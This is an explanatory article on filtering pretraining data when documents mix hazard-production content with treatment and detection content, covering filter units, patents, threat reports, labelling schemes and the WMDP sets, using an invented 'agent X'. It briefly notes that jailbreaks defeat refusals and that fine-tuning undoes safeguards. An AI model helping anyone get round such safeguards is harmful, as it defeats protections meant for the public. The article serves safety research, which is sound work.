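# Filtering training documents that mix treatment or detection content with synthesis content

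## What mixed documents are and how training text is filtered

Some language model developers use pretraining filters, which remove text about weapons and other hazards from the data before training. Mixed documents are difficult to filter because they contain both production content, which helps someone make, enhance or deploy a hazardous agent or a working attack, and defensive content, which helps someone treat, detect, prevent or respond to the same hazard. Review articles, textbooks, patents and threat reports (security researchers' published accounts of attacks and how they worked) often combine the two.

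Take an invented review article on "agent X", a hazard that does not exist. The article is 20,000 tokens long. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads, about three quarters of an English word, so the article runs to roughly 15,000 words. Its contents divide like this:

- 600 tokens of production content (3%)
- 6,000 tokens of defensive content (30%)
- 13,400 tokens of general background (67%)

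A filter could keep the article, drop it, or remove part of it. The right choice depends on the purpose of the filtering and on how the filter distinguishes one kind of text from another.

### Pretraining and the reasons for filtering it

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model. The model processes an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to predict each next token, and in doing so it picks up grammar, facts and skills. A second stage, post-training, shapes how the model behaves towards users. Anthropic says it pretrained Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, on large and diverse datasets to give it language capabilities, then post-trained it to make it an effective assistant. Rathi and Radford (2026) point out in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that models acquire useful and dangerous capabilities alike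 during pretraining. A model that trains on the agent X article learns from its 600 tokens of production content in the same way as from the other 19,400.

A developer can try to deal with this afterwards by training the model to refuse certain requests, screening its inputs and outputs, or applying "unlearning" methods that try to erase specific knowledge from the weights. But the knowledge tends to survive. Users get round refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat them, and anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model, that is, train it a little further on data they choose. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reviewed in *Deep Ignorance* earlier attempts to protect models against fine-tuning, and concluded that several hundred training steps or fewer consistently undo the protections.

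Filtering aims to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training data. EleutherAI, the non-profit laboratory that led the *Deep Ignorance* paper, argues in the accompanying blog post that even a model that answers every request can offer little help with a bomb if it never learned how to build one. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because the developer cannot monitor or recall the copies. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights openly.

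There is fairly good evidence that knowledge a language model never learned is harder to extract than knowledge it learned and was then taught to withhold. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues built still had less knowledge of the missing subject than an unfiltered one after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on it. The evidence is weaker for protein models, which learn from protein sequences instead of prose. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data. This degraded performance on viral proteins, more so in larger models. But fine-tuning on sequences from the removed families restored the lost ability, at a cost of about 80 US dollars in computing time even for the largest model.

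The two results are less contradictory than they look. Recovery took few resources for someone who already had the relevant data, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that attackers will lack good data more than computing power. They also found that a filtered model can still use the missing information when somebody puts it in the prompt. So it is roughly accurate to say that filtering makes the information harder, but not impossible, to extract. Legitimate users can also supply missing information this way. For example, a doctor could paste the agent X article into the prompt of a model that had never trained on it.

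Several developers already filter their training data, but for different things. *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (Goldman, 2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it screened the training data of its open-weight model for hazardous biosecurity knowledge, using filters first built for GPT-4o. In biology, Maiwald and colleagues report that the developers of the genome model Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and their relatives), and that the developers of the protein model ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins. The filtering described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers personal data and sexually explicit material, and the report leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future work. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed developers' public statements in 2025 and found none that gave precise details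 of what the developer had removed, how, how much, or how it had checked the result. Outsiders' knowledge of how mixed documents are handled comes from a few research papers, and very little of it comes from the makers of commercial models.

### Scores, thresholds and what a filter gets wrong

Pretraining corpora are too large for people to read, so the sorting has to be automatic. The main corpus that O'Brien and colleagues used has about 410 million documents and 500 billion tokens, an average of about 1,200 tokens per document. The agent X article is about sixteen times as long as that average. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use the same methods, divides established practice into heuristic rules and trained classifiers. A heuristic can be as simple as a list of words whose presence counts against a document.

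A classifier is a program that has learned from labelled examples to score how strongly a piece of text resembles the kind the developer wants to remove. It is usually a language model much smaller than the one being built. The developer picks a threshold and removes any text that scores above it. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes this procedure in an account of experiments at Anthropic, and explains that adjusting the threshold changes the balance between safety and usefulness.

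A score only makes sense relative to the classifier that produced it. Chen and colleagues report their main result at a threshold of 0.939, while O'Brien and colleagues settled on 0.0105 for their classifier. These numbers don't show which filter is more aggressive, but the filters' outcomes can be compared.

Suppose a corpus contains 100,000 documents, of which 500 are the kind the filter targets and the rest are harmless. The counts below are invented, and both rows use the same classifier.

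| Threshold | Documents flagged | Targeted | Harmless | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 400 | 300 | 100 | 75% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1,200 | 450 | 750 | 37.5% | 90% |

Precision is the share of flagged text that is of the targeted kind, which is 300 out of 400 in the upper row. Recall is the share of targeted text that the filter flags, which is 300 out of 500 in the same row. Collateral removal is the harmless text, including defensive text, that is removed along with the targeted text. It amounts to 100 documents at the higher threshold and 750 at the lower one. Lowering the threshold catches 150 more targeted documents but also removes 650 more harmless ones.

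The 750 wrongly removed documents are less than 1% of the corpus, but they could be a large share of its documents on treatment and detection. A classifier's mistakes are concentrated in text that resembles its target, and text about treating or detecting a hazard resembles text about producing it, partly because both use the same names and technical vocabulary. If this corpus holds 1,500 documents on treatment and detection, and all 750 come from among them, the filter has removed half of that literature while leaving more than 98% of the corpus intact. Chen and colleagues saw a milder version of this pattern when their filters were too aggressive, with the damage showing up mainly in ordinary chemistry and biology.

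### Documents, passages and tokens

The table has a column for targeted documents and a column for harmless ones, and the agent X article fits neither. Suppose the people who label the examples treat any document with production content as a target. Removing the article then counts as a success for the filter on both precision and recall, and the 6,000 tokens of defensive content lost with it are not counted as collateral removal. Measured in tokens, only 3% of the removed text was targeted, and the filter removed ten tokens of defensive content for every token of production content. Because a filter can have perfect precision over documents and terrible precision over tokens, a published figure means little unless the reader knows which unit was used.

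Filters can work with three units:

- **Document.** The whole article, book, patent or web page, as it sits in the corpus. The filter keeps all of it or none of it.
- **Passage.** A continuous stretch within a document, such as a paragraph or a section. The filter can take out one stretch and leave its neighbours.
- **Token.** The smallest piece that the model reads. The filter can, in principle, follow the edge of a sentence or a phrase.

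A classifier that never made a mistake would still have to remove all 20,000 tokens of the agent X article or none if it worked on whole documents. If it worked on passages of 500 tokens, and the production content lay within three of them, it would remove 1,500 tokens, of which 900 are harmless. If it worked on tokens, it would remove only the 600 tokens of production content. No real classifier is this accurate at any unit, and reliable labels are harder to get for tokens than for documents. Still, Rathi and Radford found, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, that filtering tokens suppressed the unwanted subject as well as filtering documents did, and did less damage to the model's ability in neighbouring subjects.

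A filter that works on whole documents must either keep a mixed document, which leaves production content in the training data, or drop it, which removes defensive content. Either choice is an error, and a better classifier does not help, because the document does contain both kinds of content.

The error of keeping the article may matter even though 600 tokens are a tiny part of a long text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from occasional scraps in its English training documents. Short stretches inside unrelated documents can evidently add up, and a filter that always keeps mixed documents will let many of them through. *DETER* (2026), a paper on suppressing knowledge during pretraining, points out that token filtering goes further than document filtering because it also removes medical spans from the documents that a document filter retains,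 and this may matter more as models grow. The comparison with French is limited, because a language recurs in fragments all over the internet, whereas a specific production step may appear in very few places, and it isn't clear how much a model would retain from one of them.

The running example also makes filtering look easier than it is, because it assumes that every token of the article can be marked as production, defence or background. A clinician may need to know how agent X behaves in the body in order to treat it, and an attacker may need the same fact in order to use it. This is shared content, and no filter can separate its two uses, however small the units it removes. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of the company's models, says more broadly in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the information that goes into a biological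 weapon also goes into the antidote or the vaccine. Her claim does describe the content that remains after the easily separated passages have been removed, but it is probably too broad for the agent X review as a whole, where a good part of the defensive content, such as how to organise a ward or when to call a specialist, would be of no interest to an attacker.

The main studies of filtering training data for language models acknowledge this problem but mostly do not address it. Chen and colleagues call it an open question how far targeted changes to the data can single out harmful information when some of it is dual-use, meaning useful for both good and bad ends. O'Brien and colleagues say they do not confront the grey areas and instead take an existing benchmark as their target. Rathi and Radford concede that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information, but think it is the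 safer option while protections added after training remain so weak.

There is also a reasonable argument that developers worry too much about removing defensive text. One of EleutherAI's filters removed about 10% of the training data, much of it benign, and the resulting models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one on most general tests. EleutherAI came to believe that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. However, those tests cover general knowledge, reading comprehension and common sense, and don't separately measure what a model knows about treating or detecting a hazardous agent, which is where any damage from a filter aimed at such agents would appear.

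The central question about mixed documents is how large an error it is to drop them, measured by both the defensive content the filter removes along with the production content and the defensive knowledge the model loses as a result. These two quantities can differ because other documents may contain the same information. Losing all 6,000 tokens of the review would hardly affect the model if a hundred other documents in the corpus describe the treatment for agent X, but if the review is the only source, the model would learn nothing about the treatment.

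## Where reviews, textbooks, patents and threat reports put each kind of content

How much of a mixed document a filter can keep depends on where the author put the production content. A filter can remove a single section if all the production content is there, but it has to cut much more finely if that content shares sentences with advice on detection and treatment. The four genres place production content differently because different people write them for different readers, and because the law specifies what a patent must disclose.

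### Review articles

Researchers write reviews for other researchers, clinicians and students who are new to a subject. A review often covers a toxin's properties, production, detection and treatment under one title, so that readers don't have to work through dozens or hundreds of separate papers. Reviews include production because laboratories need samples of a hazard to test drugs and detectors against, and because investigators can sometimes work out from the impurities in a sample how somebody made it.

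The agent X article could have this layout:

| Section | Tokens | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction and history | 3,000 | Background |
| Properties and effects on the body | 4,000 | Background |
| Production | 1,500 | 600 tokens of production content, 900 of background |
| Detection | 2,500 | Defensive |
| Treatment | 3,500 | Defensive |
| References | 5,500 | Background |

In this version, most of the content can be sorted by heading. Cutting the production section removes all the production content, along with some background, such as the history of manufacturing and the laws that restrict it. Real reviews usually separate the content less cleanly. The detection section may mention how a laboratory made its test samples, and the section on properties probably contains much shared content.

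A review also tends to summarise a method in a sentence or two and cite the paper that has the details. This makes it a weaker guide to production than the papers it cites, but it helps a reader find them.

Reviews are fairly long. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes an open collection of training text that includes PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. Articles of all types in that archive average about 31 kilobytes, or roughly 9,000 tokens at the collection's average number of bytes per token. The agent X review is about twice that length.

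### Textbooks

Most of the production content in a textbook is there to teach general technique. A chapter on how to grow and purify bacteria may never mention weapons, yet give an attacker more practical help than a chapter on biological weapons that is mostly history and policy. Chapter titles are therefore a poor guide to what a filter should remove.

Textbooks have the advantage that a filter can remove one chapter and leave the others readable. But if the treatment chapter relies on a cross-reference to a removed chapter to explain how a toxin acts, the model learns the treatment without the explanation. A filter that scores each chapter separately may also keep two chapters that are harmless on their own but informative together.

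The largest book collection in the Pile, a mix of fiction and non-fiction, averages 538 KiB per book, or about 160,000 tokens, which is eight times the length of the agent X review. A filter that treated a book of that length as a single document could remove the whole book because of a few pages.

The corpus may already have split the book into pieces. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer collection made only of public domain and openly licensed text. The raw collection includes 62,269 documents from LibreTexts, a catalogue of over 3,000 open-access textbooks. That is about twenty documents per textbook, which suggests that the books entered the corpus in pieces, perhaps chapter by chapter. A document filter applied to those pieces would behave much like a passage filter applied to whole books.

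### Patents

Inventors write patents, usually with an attorney's help, for the examiners who decide whether to grant them and for the competitors and courts who may read them later. The inventor gets the right to exclude others from the invention for a time, and in exchange must teach the public how to make and use it. US law (35 U.S.C. 112(a), as quoted by the US Patent and Trademark Office) requires a description in "full, clear, concise, and exact terms" that would enable a person skilled in the field to make and use the invention. Lawyers call this requirement enablement. The office's *Enablement of Chemical/Biotechnical Applications* explains that it exists so that the public will have the invention once the patent expires.

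European law is similar. Article 83 of the European Patent Convention requires applicants to disclose the invention clearly and completely enough for a skilled person to carry it out (European Patent Office, *Article 83 Disclosure of the invention*). They must disclose at least one way of doing so, and the whole application counts towards this, including its examples (European Patent Office, *Sufficiency of disclosure*).

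The duty covers the claimed invention. The inventor of a drug for agent X has to explain how to make the drug, but may not need to explain how to make agent X. The problem arises when the treatment or test depends on the hazard, as when a vaccine contains a weakened form of it or a test needs a purified piece of it for comparison. USPTO's *The Enablement Requirement*, a chapter of the manual that US examiners follow, treats the availability of starting materials as a key issue, and gives the example of a microorganism strain that researchers can obtain only after extensive screening. If a method requires apparatus or chemicals that are not readily available, the application also has to disclose them sufficiently.

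Under the same chapter, applicants need not teach what is already well known in their field, and preferably leave it out. They can also omit detailed procedures that a skilled reader could manage without. Production content is therefore more likely to be new in a patent than in a textbook, and a filter that misses it may let through something that appears nowhere else in the corpus.

Two court cases in the chapter show roughly how much detail a patent needs. *In re Wands* (1988) concerned an antibody-based test for a hepatitis B protein. The court held that a skilled reader could obtain the antibodies from the patent's directions without undue experimentation. The required directions were for obtaining the antibodies, which are harmless. *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023) concerned antibodies that act on cholesterol. Amgen had identified 26 of them by their amino acid sequences but claimed every antibody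 that did the same job, a class of millions. The Supreme Court held the claims invalid and wrote that "the more one claims, the more one must enable". An applicant who wants broad protection therefore has a reason to include more production detail.

Patents follow a standard plan, which helps a filter. Suzgun, Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues (2022), in *The Harvard USPTO Patent Dataset*, measured the sections of 4.5 million US applications. The background section, which introduces the field and earlier work, averages 627 tokens. The claims, which define what the applicant wants to protect, average 1,272. The detailed description averages 11,856 and probably holds most of the production content, often in worked examples. Some of these examples are "prophetic", meaning they describe predicted results of work nobody has done. A classifier would probably score a prophetic example as highly as a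 real one, although the prophetic one may be a less reliable guide for an attacker.

According to *Evaluating Generative Patent Language Models* (2022), a patent's background is written for a non-technical audience and its claims for patent professionals. Claims often depend on earlier claims, so a filter that removes one may leave others that make little sense.

Patents vary a lot in total length. In the larger of two sets of patents in *DAPFAM* (2025), a dataset for testing patent search, the mean is about 11,090 tokens and the median is 7,432. The smaller set, drawn from highly cited patents, averages 20,448 tokens, about the length of the agent X review. Most US applications become public eighteen months after the earliest filing date, as Suzgun and colleagues note, so a production method can enter a training corpus even if the examiner later rejects the application.

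### Threat reports

Analysts at security companies write threat reports for people who defend computer networks. *Plug. Play. Persist. Inside a Ready-to-Go Havoc C2 Infrastructure* (2025), a report on a piece of malicious software, names two groups of readers: threat hunters, who search a network for intruders, and monitoring teams, who write and adjust the alerts. Both need indicators of compromise, which are traces such as a file's digital fingerprint or a web address the attacker used. They also need to know how the attack proceeds, because an attacker can change an address in minutes but is slower to change methods. Analysts may include some of the malicious code so that others can check the findings and write their own detection rules.

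Some threat reports separate different kinds of content. The reports generated by *TIBlender* (2026), an automated system that collects evidence from social media, have eleven sections, including separate ones for recommendations, indicators, attack techniques and the attack timeline. Reports written by people separate content less strictly. *Kitten or Panda?* (2025) examined where reports put technique identifiers, which are codes from a public catalogue of attack methods. The codes are usually in a table at the end but can also appear throughout the text, and some reports mention a technique without giving its code.

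A filter should not treat all of this as production content. An identifier is a label for a method, and a sentence reporting that the intruders hid their files does not give anyone a working attack. Code and exact commands are the main material that might, and code is hard to find automatically. Jang, Cui and colleagues (2024) studied how to train a model on threat reports in *Ignore Me But Don't Replace Me*, and left code blocks and file paths out of their automatic search because extracting them precisely takes considerable effort.

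Threat reports are short and narrow in subject. About three quarters of the 204 reports in *Time for aCTIon* (2023) focus on one piece of malware. *CyNER* (2022) collected about 60 reports with 106,991 tokens, or about 1,800 each. The researchers extracted the clean text by hand, so the original pages may well have been longer. Jang and colleagues trained on 34,000 technical articles that were a little shorter, at about 5 kilobytes each on average. Dropping one report removes far less text than dropping a patent, but it may remove the only public description of a piece of malware.

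### Separate, interleaved and shared content

Across the four genres, production and defensive content combine in three ways, and a single document can contain all of them.

**Separate blocks.** Many textbooks and some reviews give each kind of content its own section or chapter, as the agent X review above does. Patents do this in part. A passage filter can handle this layout well if it cuts near the headings.

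**Interleaved content.** Both kinds appear in the same paragraph or sentence, but in different words. Take this invented sentence:

> After making agent X by doing A and then B, the team gave drug Y to the exposed mice, and all of them recovered.

When a sentence contains both the synthesis steps and a result for drug Y, a filter that removes whole sentences loses the result. A filter that works on tokens can remove "by doing A and then B" and leave a sentence that still makes sense. Worked examples in patents often combine synthesis and results in this way, because the inventor makes a material and then tests it.

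Threat reports put technical identifiers throughout their descriptions of attacks. Jang and colleagues give an example sentence in which one malicious program installs another, with the file's fingerprint and the address it came from mid-sentence. They counted seven types of identifier, including addresses, fingerprints and the reference numbers of known vulnerabilities, and found one about every 36 words in their expert-level articles. When they replaced every identifier with a label for its type, the resulting model did better on tasks such as finding the names of malware in a text, but worse at filling in missing security terms, especially near where fingerprints and similar codes had been. Removing small pieces of text can evidently affect what a model learns from the words around them.

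Finding the right sentences is also hard. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a method that puts a marker before hazardous sentences in a set of biology papers instead of deleting them. It scores each sentence by comparing it with two groups of sentences, one containing words about manipulating organisms and the other containing clinical words. A sentence gets a marker if it is close enough to the manipulation group and far enough from the clinical one. A low threshold causes harmless material to be marked too, while a high threshold leaves hazardous material unmarked. A sentence that mixes both vocabularies, like the one about drug Y, would probably score near the middle, where a small change in the threshold could change whether it gets marked.

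**Shared content.** The same words serve both purposes. Here is another invented sentence:

> Agent X breaks down within an hour in sunlight but lasts for days in the dark.

This information could help a hospital decide how long to keep a room closed or an attacker decide when to strike. The table shows what each learns if the filter leaves only part of the sentence.

| Text that remains | The hospital learns | The attacker learns |
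|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence | How long to close any room | To strike at night |
| "Agent X breaks down within an hour in sunlight" | How long to close a sunlit room | To avoid daylight |
| "Agent X lasts for days in the dark" | How long to close a dark room | To choose a dark place |
| Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

When a statement is useful to both readers, a filter can't keep it for one and remove it for the other, whatever unit the filter works on. Rathi and Radford make a related point about dual-use information: developers care about what the model does for its users, but filtering acts on the model's knowledge. A developer can still remove a shared statement and accept the loss, or keep it and accept the risk.

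It would be useful to know how much of a typical mixed document falls under each pattern, because this limits what finer filtering can achieve. A passage filter could keep nearly all the defensive text in patents if most of their production content is in separate blocks, but if most of it is shared, filtering by token instead of by passage would save very little.

### How these documents enter training corpora

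The form a document takes in a corpus can matter as much as its original layout. The Pile and the Common Pile both include papers, books and patents, and both report each source's share of the training data.

| Type of text | The Pile | The Common Pile's training mix |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | 3.65%, background sections only | 4.13%, whole patents |
| Research papers | 14.40% from PubMed Central | 27.41% from peS2o, 3.68% from PubMed Central |
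| Books | 12.07% from Books3 | 1.80% from open-access books, 0.54% from LibreTexts |
| General web pages | 18.11% from Common Crawl | 8.72% from Common Crawl |

The table leaves out some smaller sources and a few unrelated ones, such as computer code. Neither corpus has a separate published figure for reviews, which are included among the research papers. The peS2o collection covers all scientific fields, but about 39% of its papers are in medicine, so it probably holds many documents that a biology filter would flag.

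The two corpora treat patents very differently. The patent office's archives contained the full text of all US patents granted from 1976 to September 2020, according to the *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022), but Gao and colleagues used only the background sections. They chose these sections because they contain a large amount of technical writing for a non-technical audience, and did not mention safety as a reason. The choice still kept most production content from patents out of the Pile. The background makes up about 5% of a patent, judging by the section lengths that Suzgun and colleagues measured, or closer to 11%, judging by average document sizes in the two corpora.

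Keeping only the background sections is a crude filter, but it's easy to run and needs no classifier. It removes most of the defensive content, because it discards the detailed descriptions of treatments, and it doesn't guarantee that production content is gone. According to the USPTO manual, any part of a patent can help to enable the invention, including a background section that criticises the earlier methods it discusses.

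Kandpal and colleagues kept the background, description and claims of each patent together. Patents make up 36% of the text in the Common Pile after cleaning, but the researchers reduced them to about 4% of the training mix, partly because patents are repetitive and use unusual wording. A training run on one trillion tokens covers about a quarter of the patent text but goes through the peS2o papers six times. If a production step appeared once in a patent and once in a review from peS2o, the run would on average include the review's version about 24 times as often. A developer with limited time to check a filter's decisions might therefore do better to start with the sources that the training run repeats.

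Threat reports have no row in the table because neither corpus lists them as a source. They mostly enter a corpus among ordinary web pages, and the Common Pile takes only openly licensed pages, which probably excludes many reports by security companies. Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026), in *RedSage*, ran a classifier over FineWeb, a more typical corpus of cleaned web pages with about 15 trillion tokens. It flagged about 89.8 billion tokens, or 0.6%, as cybersecurity text, which is an upper limit for threat reports because they are only part of that text. Developers who want more of this material collect it directly. The training text for *CySecBERT* (2022), a language model for security work, includes over 151,000 posts from 38 blogs, which contain threat notifications alongside information on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them.

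Ordinary cleaning can remove defensive content from threat reports before any hazard filter runs. Kandpal and colleagues replaced email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses with placeholders in most of their sources, including the web pages, to protect personal data. In a threat report, an email or IP address is often an indicator of compromise. Jang and colleagues found about 2,500 IP addresses per million words in their expert-level articles, against 15 in a general web corpus. Some addresses will survive the cleaning because analysts often put brackets around the dots to prevent accidental clicks. Cleaning removes the rest but leaves the description of the attack, and a developer who measures only what the hazard filter removes will miss this loss.

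## Deciding which content must go and labelling examples

A developer who knows which parts of a mixed document describe production still has to decide how much of the document the filter should target. The classifier learns this from labelled examples. If the labellers mark the whole agent X review as hazardous, the classifier learns that text about treating agent X is hazardous, and a better classifier only learns this more accurately. The labellers therefore decide what happens to most mixed documents before anyone chooses a classifier or a threshold.

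### Labels for topic, harmfulness and use

A topic label records whether a text is about agent X, while a harmfulness label records whether it has enough detail to help someone make or use agent X. Labellers can also mark production, defensive and shared content separately, so one document can have all three labels. The table shows four invented texts labelled under each scheme.

| Text | Topic label | Harmfulness label | Separate labels |
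|---|---|---|---|
| The agent X review | Remove | Remove | Production, defensive and shared parts |
| A hospital guideline on treating agent X | Remove | Keep | Defensive |
| A news story about agent X | Remove | Keep | None of the three |
| A laboratory manual that explains the hardest step but never names agent X | Keep | Remove | Production |

Topic labels are quick to assign, because a labeller can often work from the title, but they put a treatment guideline in the same class as a synthesis recipe. The developers of the genome model Evo 2 accepted this limitation when they excluded from its training data the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes, including any that researchers use in vaccines.

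If labels are based on harmfulness, the filter can keep the guideline and the news story, and labellers can grade harmfulness on a scale. The dataset in *BioShield* (2026), a proposed firewall for biology models, gives a routine question about a patient's cough a harm score of 1, and a question about designing experiments on the spread of a respiratory virus a score of 4. A topic label for respiratory disease would not distinguish the two. But labelling the whole review for harmfulness has the same effect as labelling it by topic, because one section is enough to make the document harmful. To separate the review's 600 tokens of production content from the rest, labellers need to label individual passages.

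Separate labels let the developer see what a rule would remove before applying it. Suppose the labellers find 400 tokens of shared content in the review's section on properties. Removing only production content would take out 600 tokens, and removing shared content as well would take out 1,000. The developer can change the rule later without relabelling anything. They can also count how much defensive content each version removes, which a single label of harmful or harmless wouldn't allow.

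Having specialists label examples is slow. For *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of risky scientific answers from language models, three doctoral candidates in the relevant field independently labelled each of 173 samples. They gave separate scores for how usable the information was and how much new risk it added. Each sample took an average of 1.47 hours to label, plus 0.62 hours for each of two rounds of checking. Few developers could label a large set of full-length papers this way.

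### How the WMDP biology papers got their labels

O'Brien and colleagues trained their filters mainly on biology papers that already had labels. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) had released these papers in *The WMDP Benchmark*, alongside 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The questions test knowledge that is close to weapons work but safe to publish, so a model's score is a proxy for its knowledge of more dangerous material.

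The question writers asked mostly about offensive knowledge because they thought removing defensive knowledge, such as biosafety protocols, could prevent beneficial uses. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. Even so, 345 of the 1,520 biology questions (nearly a quarter) concern viral vectors, which are viruses that researchers adapt to carry genes into cells. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this work has significant benefits for treatments such as gene therapy, but they believe that wide public access to the information would do little good and could do harm.

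The papers come from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, and form two sets. The forget set represents the knowledge that a model should lack, and the retain set represents the knowledge that it should keep. O'Brien and colleagues give the numbers:

- **Forget set:** 24,453 papers, including those that the question writers drew on.
- **Retain set:** 66,360 papers from across general biology. Li and colleagues left out anything in the forget set and used keywords to exclude papers on the hazardous topics.

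Each label applies to a whole paper, although a question may test a single fact from it. The forget set has about sixteen papers for every biology question, and Li and colleagues did not publish which question came from which paper, so nobody outside the project can trace a label back to the passage that justified it. Labelling whole papers is at least feasible. By comparison, at the rate in *SciHazard*, labelling all 90,813 papers would take about 246,000 hours, or 123 years of full-time work for one person.

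A paper in the forget set might explain how a virus adapts to a new host, then report a vaccine trial, a new diagnostic test and a year of surveillance data. The vaccine, test and surveillance material all receives the forget label too. The retain set probably does little to correct this, because the keyword exclusion would have removed many purely defensive papers on the same viruses. The classifier's training data therefore contains few examples of harmless text about hazardous viruses, so the classifier can separate the two sets fairly well by topic alone.

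The effects are visible in O'Brien and colleagues' filters. They had a language model extract scientific terms from 15,231 of the forget papers, then asked it to confirm that each term was relevant to biological risk. The final blocklist has 6,178 terms, including "inactivated vaccine" and "virological surveillance". A term stayed on the list only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in forget papers. Defensive terms can pass that test when the forget set includes papers about vaccines and surveillance.

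For the classifier, they also had a model rewrite each forget paper as an article, a lecture and an exam, so that the classifier would recognise the same knowledge outside scientific papers. Every version kept the original paper's label, so an exam with questions only about the vaccine trial would still count as hazardous. If the label on a mixed paper is doubtful, about four documents end up with that doubtful label.

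A language model that read web pages produced the remaining labels. O'Brien and colleagues instructed it to mark a document as hazardous if it matched any one of their criteria or was borderline, and to lean toward that label for technical text related to COVID. They redacted the criteria from the published prompt. Under these instructions, the agent X review would count as hazardous even though only 3% of it is production content.

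Whether a filter has made a mistake depends on whether documents are labelled by topic or by production content. A random sample of what one of O'Brien and colleagues' filters removed includes a Wikipedia article on combining antibiotics to treat resistant infections. They list drugs and antimicrobial resistance among the subjects of likely correct removals from Wikipedia. Removing the article may be right by topic, but a labeller looking for production content would have kept it. O'Brien and colleagues do count the removal of a lot of non-technical writing about COVID as likely mistakes, and the sample includes a news report on oil prices during the pandemic.

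Li and colleagues saw a related problem when they used the forget set for unlearning. A model's accuracy on introductory virology questions fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing, while its accuracy on college biology barely changed. The labels may not be the main cause, because Li and colleagues used general encyclopaedia text instead of the biology retain set, and they suggest that the biology set could make unlearning more precise.

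Their cybersecurity set shows that labels can be more selective. A language model scored passages from GitHub on a scale of 0 to 10 for detailed offensive procedures, and Li and colleagues kept only those that scored at least 9. They told the model not to count text about hacking that lacked enough detail to carry out an attack. A threat report would probably score low if it described an intrusion in general terms and high if it included working attack code. But the matching retain set comes from searches on general computing subjects, such as databases and operating systems, and none of the search terms is about defending a network. A classifier trained on these two sets would still have few examples of defensive security text to leave alone.

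Rathi and Radford found that randomly flipping labels made filtering substantially worse. Errors from whole-paper labels may be more harmful than random ones because they repeatedly mark defensive content as hazardous, so adding more papers labelled the same way would not average them out.

### Using a language model to label papers

A developer who can't pay experts can have a language model label the examples. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried this on bioRxiv, where biologists post papers before peer review. They suggest their method could help developers choose what to filter from training data.

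They started with 52,713 English-language preprints from 2024 and 2025, and used only titles and abstracts. A search for agent names, technical protocols and policy terms kept 2,361 of them, or 4.5%. From these they took the 1,000 most recent and had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, score each one from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria:

- Nine for "dual-use research of concern", a US policy category for research that others could misuse.
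- Three for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential.
- Five for technical detail, such as production methods and synthesis routes, which they call governance criteria.

The model scored every preprint three times, with the criteria in a different order each time. A preprint was flagged if its average score on any criterion reached 3. Of the 1,000 preprints, 232 were flagged, with 114 flagged on the first group of criteria, 142 on the second and 53 on the third, including some overlap. If the same share held for the other 1,361 preprints that passed the keyword search, the flagged ones would make up about 1% of the original collection.

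To see whether the model scored consistently, Sharma and colleagues calculated Krippendorff's alpha for each criterion. The statistic compares the disagreement between runs with the disagreement that chance would produce:

> alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. At 0.33, the runs disagree about two thirds as much as chance would predict, and at 0.80 only a fifth as much. By convention, 0.80 is the minimum for reliable conclusions and 0.67 the minimum for tentative ones. The researchers repeated the test with a second model, gpt-oss-120b.

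| Criterion | GPT-4.1 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Enhanced harm potential | 0.797 | 0.519 |
| Pathogen with pandemic potential | 0.784 | 0.835 |
| Culture and production | 0.535 | 0.424 |
| Scaled production | 0.531 | 0.248 |
| Weaponisation details | 0.395 | 0.500 |
| Synthesis routes | 0.332 | 0.307 |

GPT-4.1 was least consistent on synthesis routes and most consistent on enhanced harm potential, but its consistency did not quite reach 0.80 on any of the 17 criteria. Both models were fairly consistent in recognising a dangerous pathogen, which is close to a topic label, but inconsistent on the criteria nearest to production content. A filter for production content would depend on those criteria, so this is a bad sign for using a model to label it.

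However, the result has several possible explanations. Abstracts rarely describe methods in detail, so the model may have inferred scores from limited information, and full papers might give steadier scores. The criterion for synthesis routes also covers ways to acquire an agent outside regulated channels, so different runs could reasonably focus on different parts. When nearly every paper scores zero on a criterion, the disagreement expected by chance is also small, so a few changed scores can lower alpha sharply.

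Agreement between runs also doesn't measure accuracy, because a model can repeat the same mistake three times. Sharma and colleagues had no large-scale human validation, and they describe the five governance criteria as preliminary. Scores differed greatly between models. On the preprints that passed the keyword search, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 1.16 across the criteria, and gpt-oss-120b gave 0.19.

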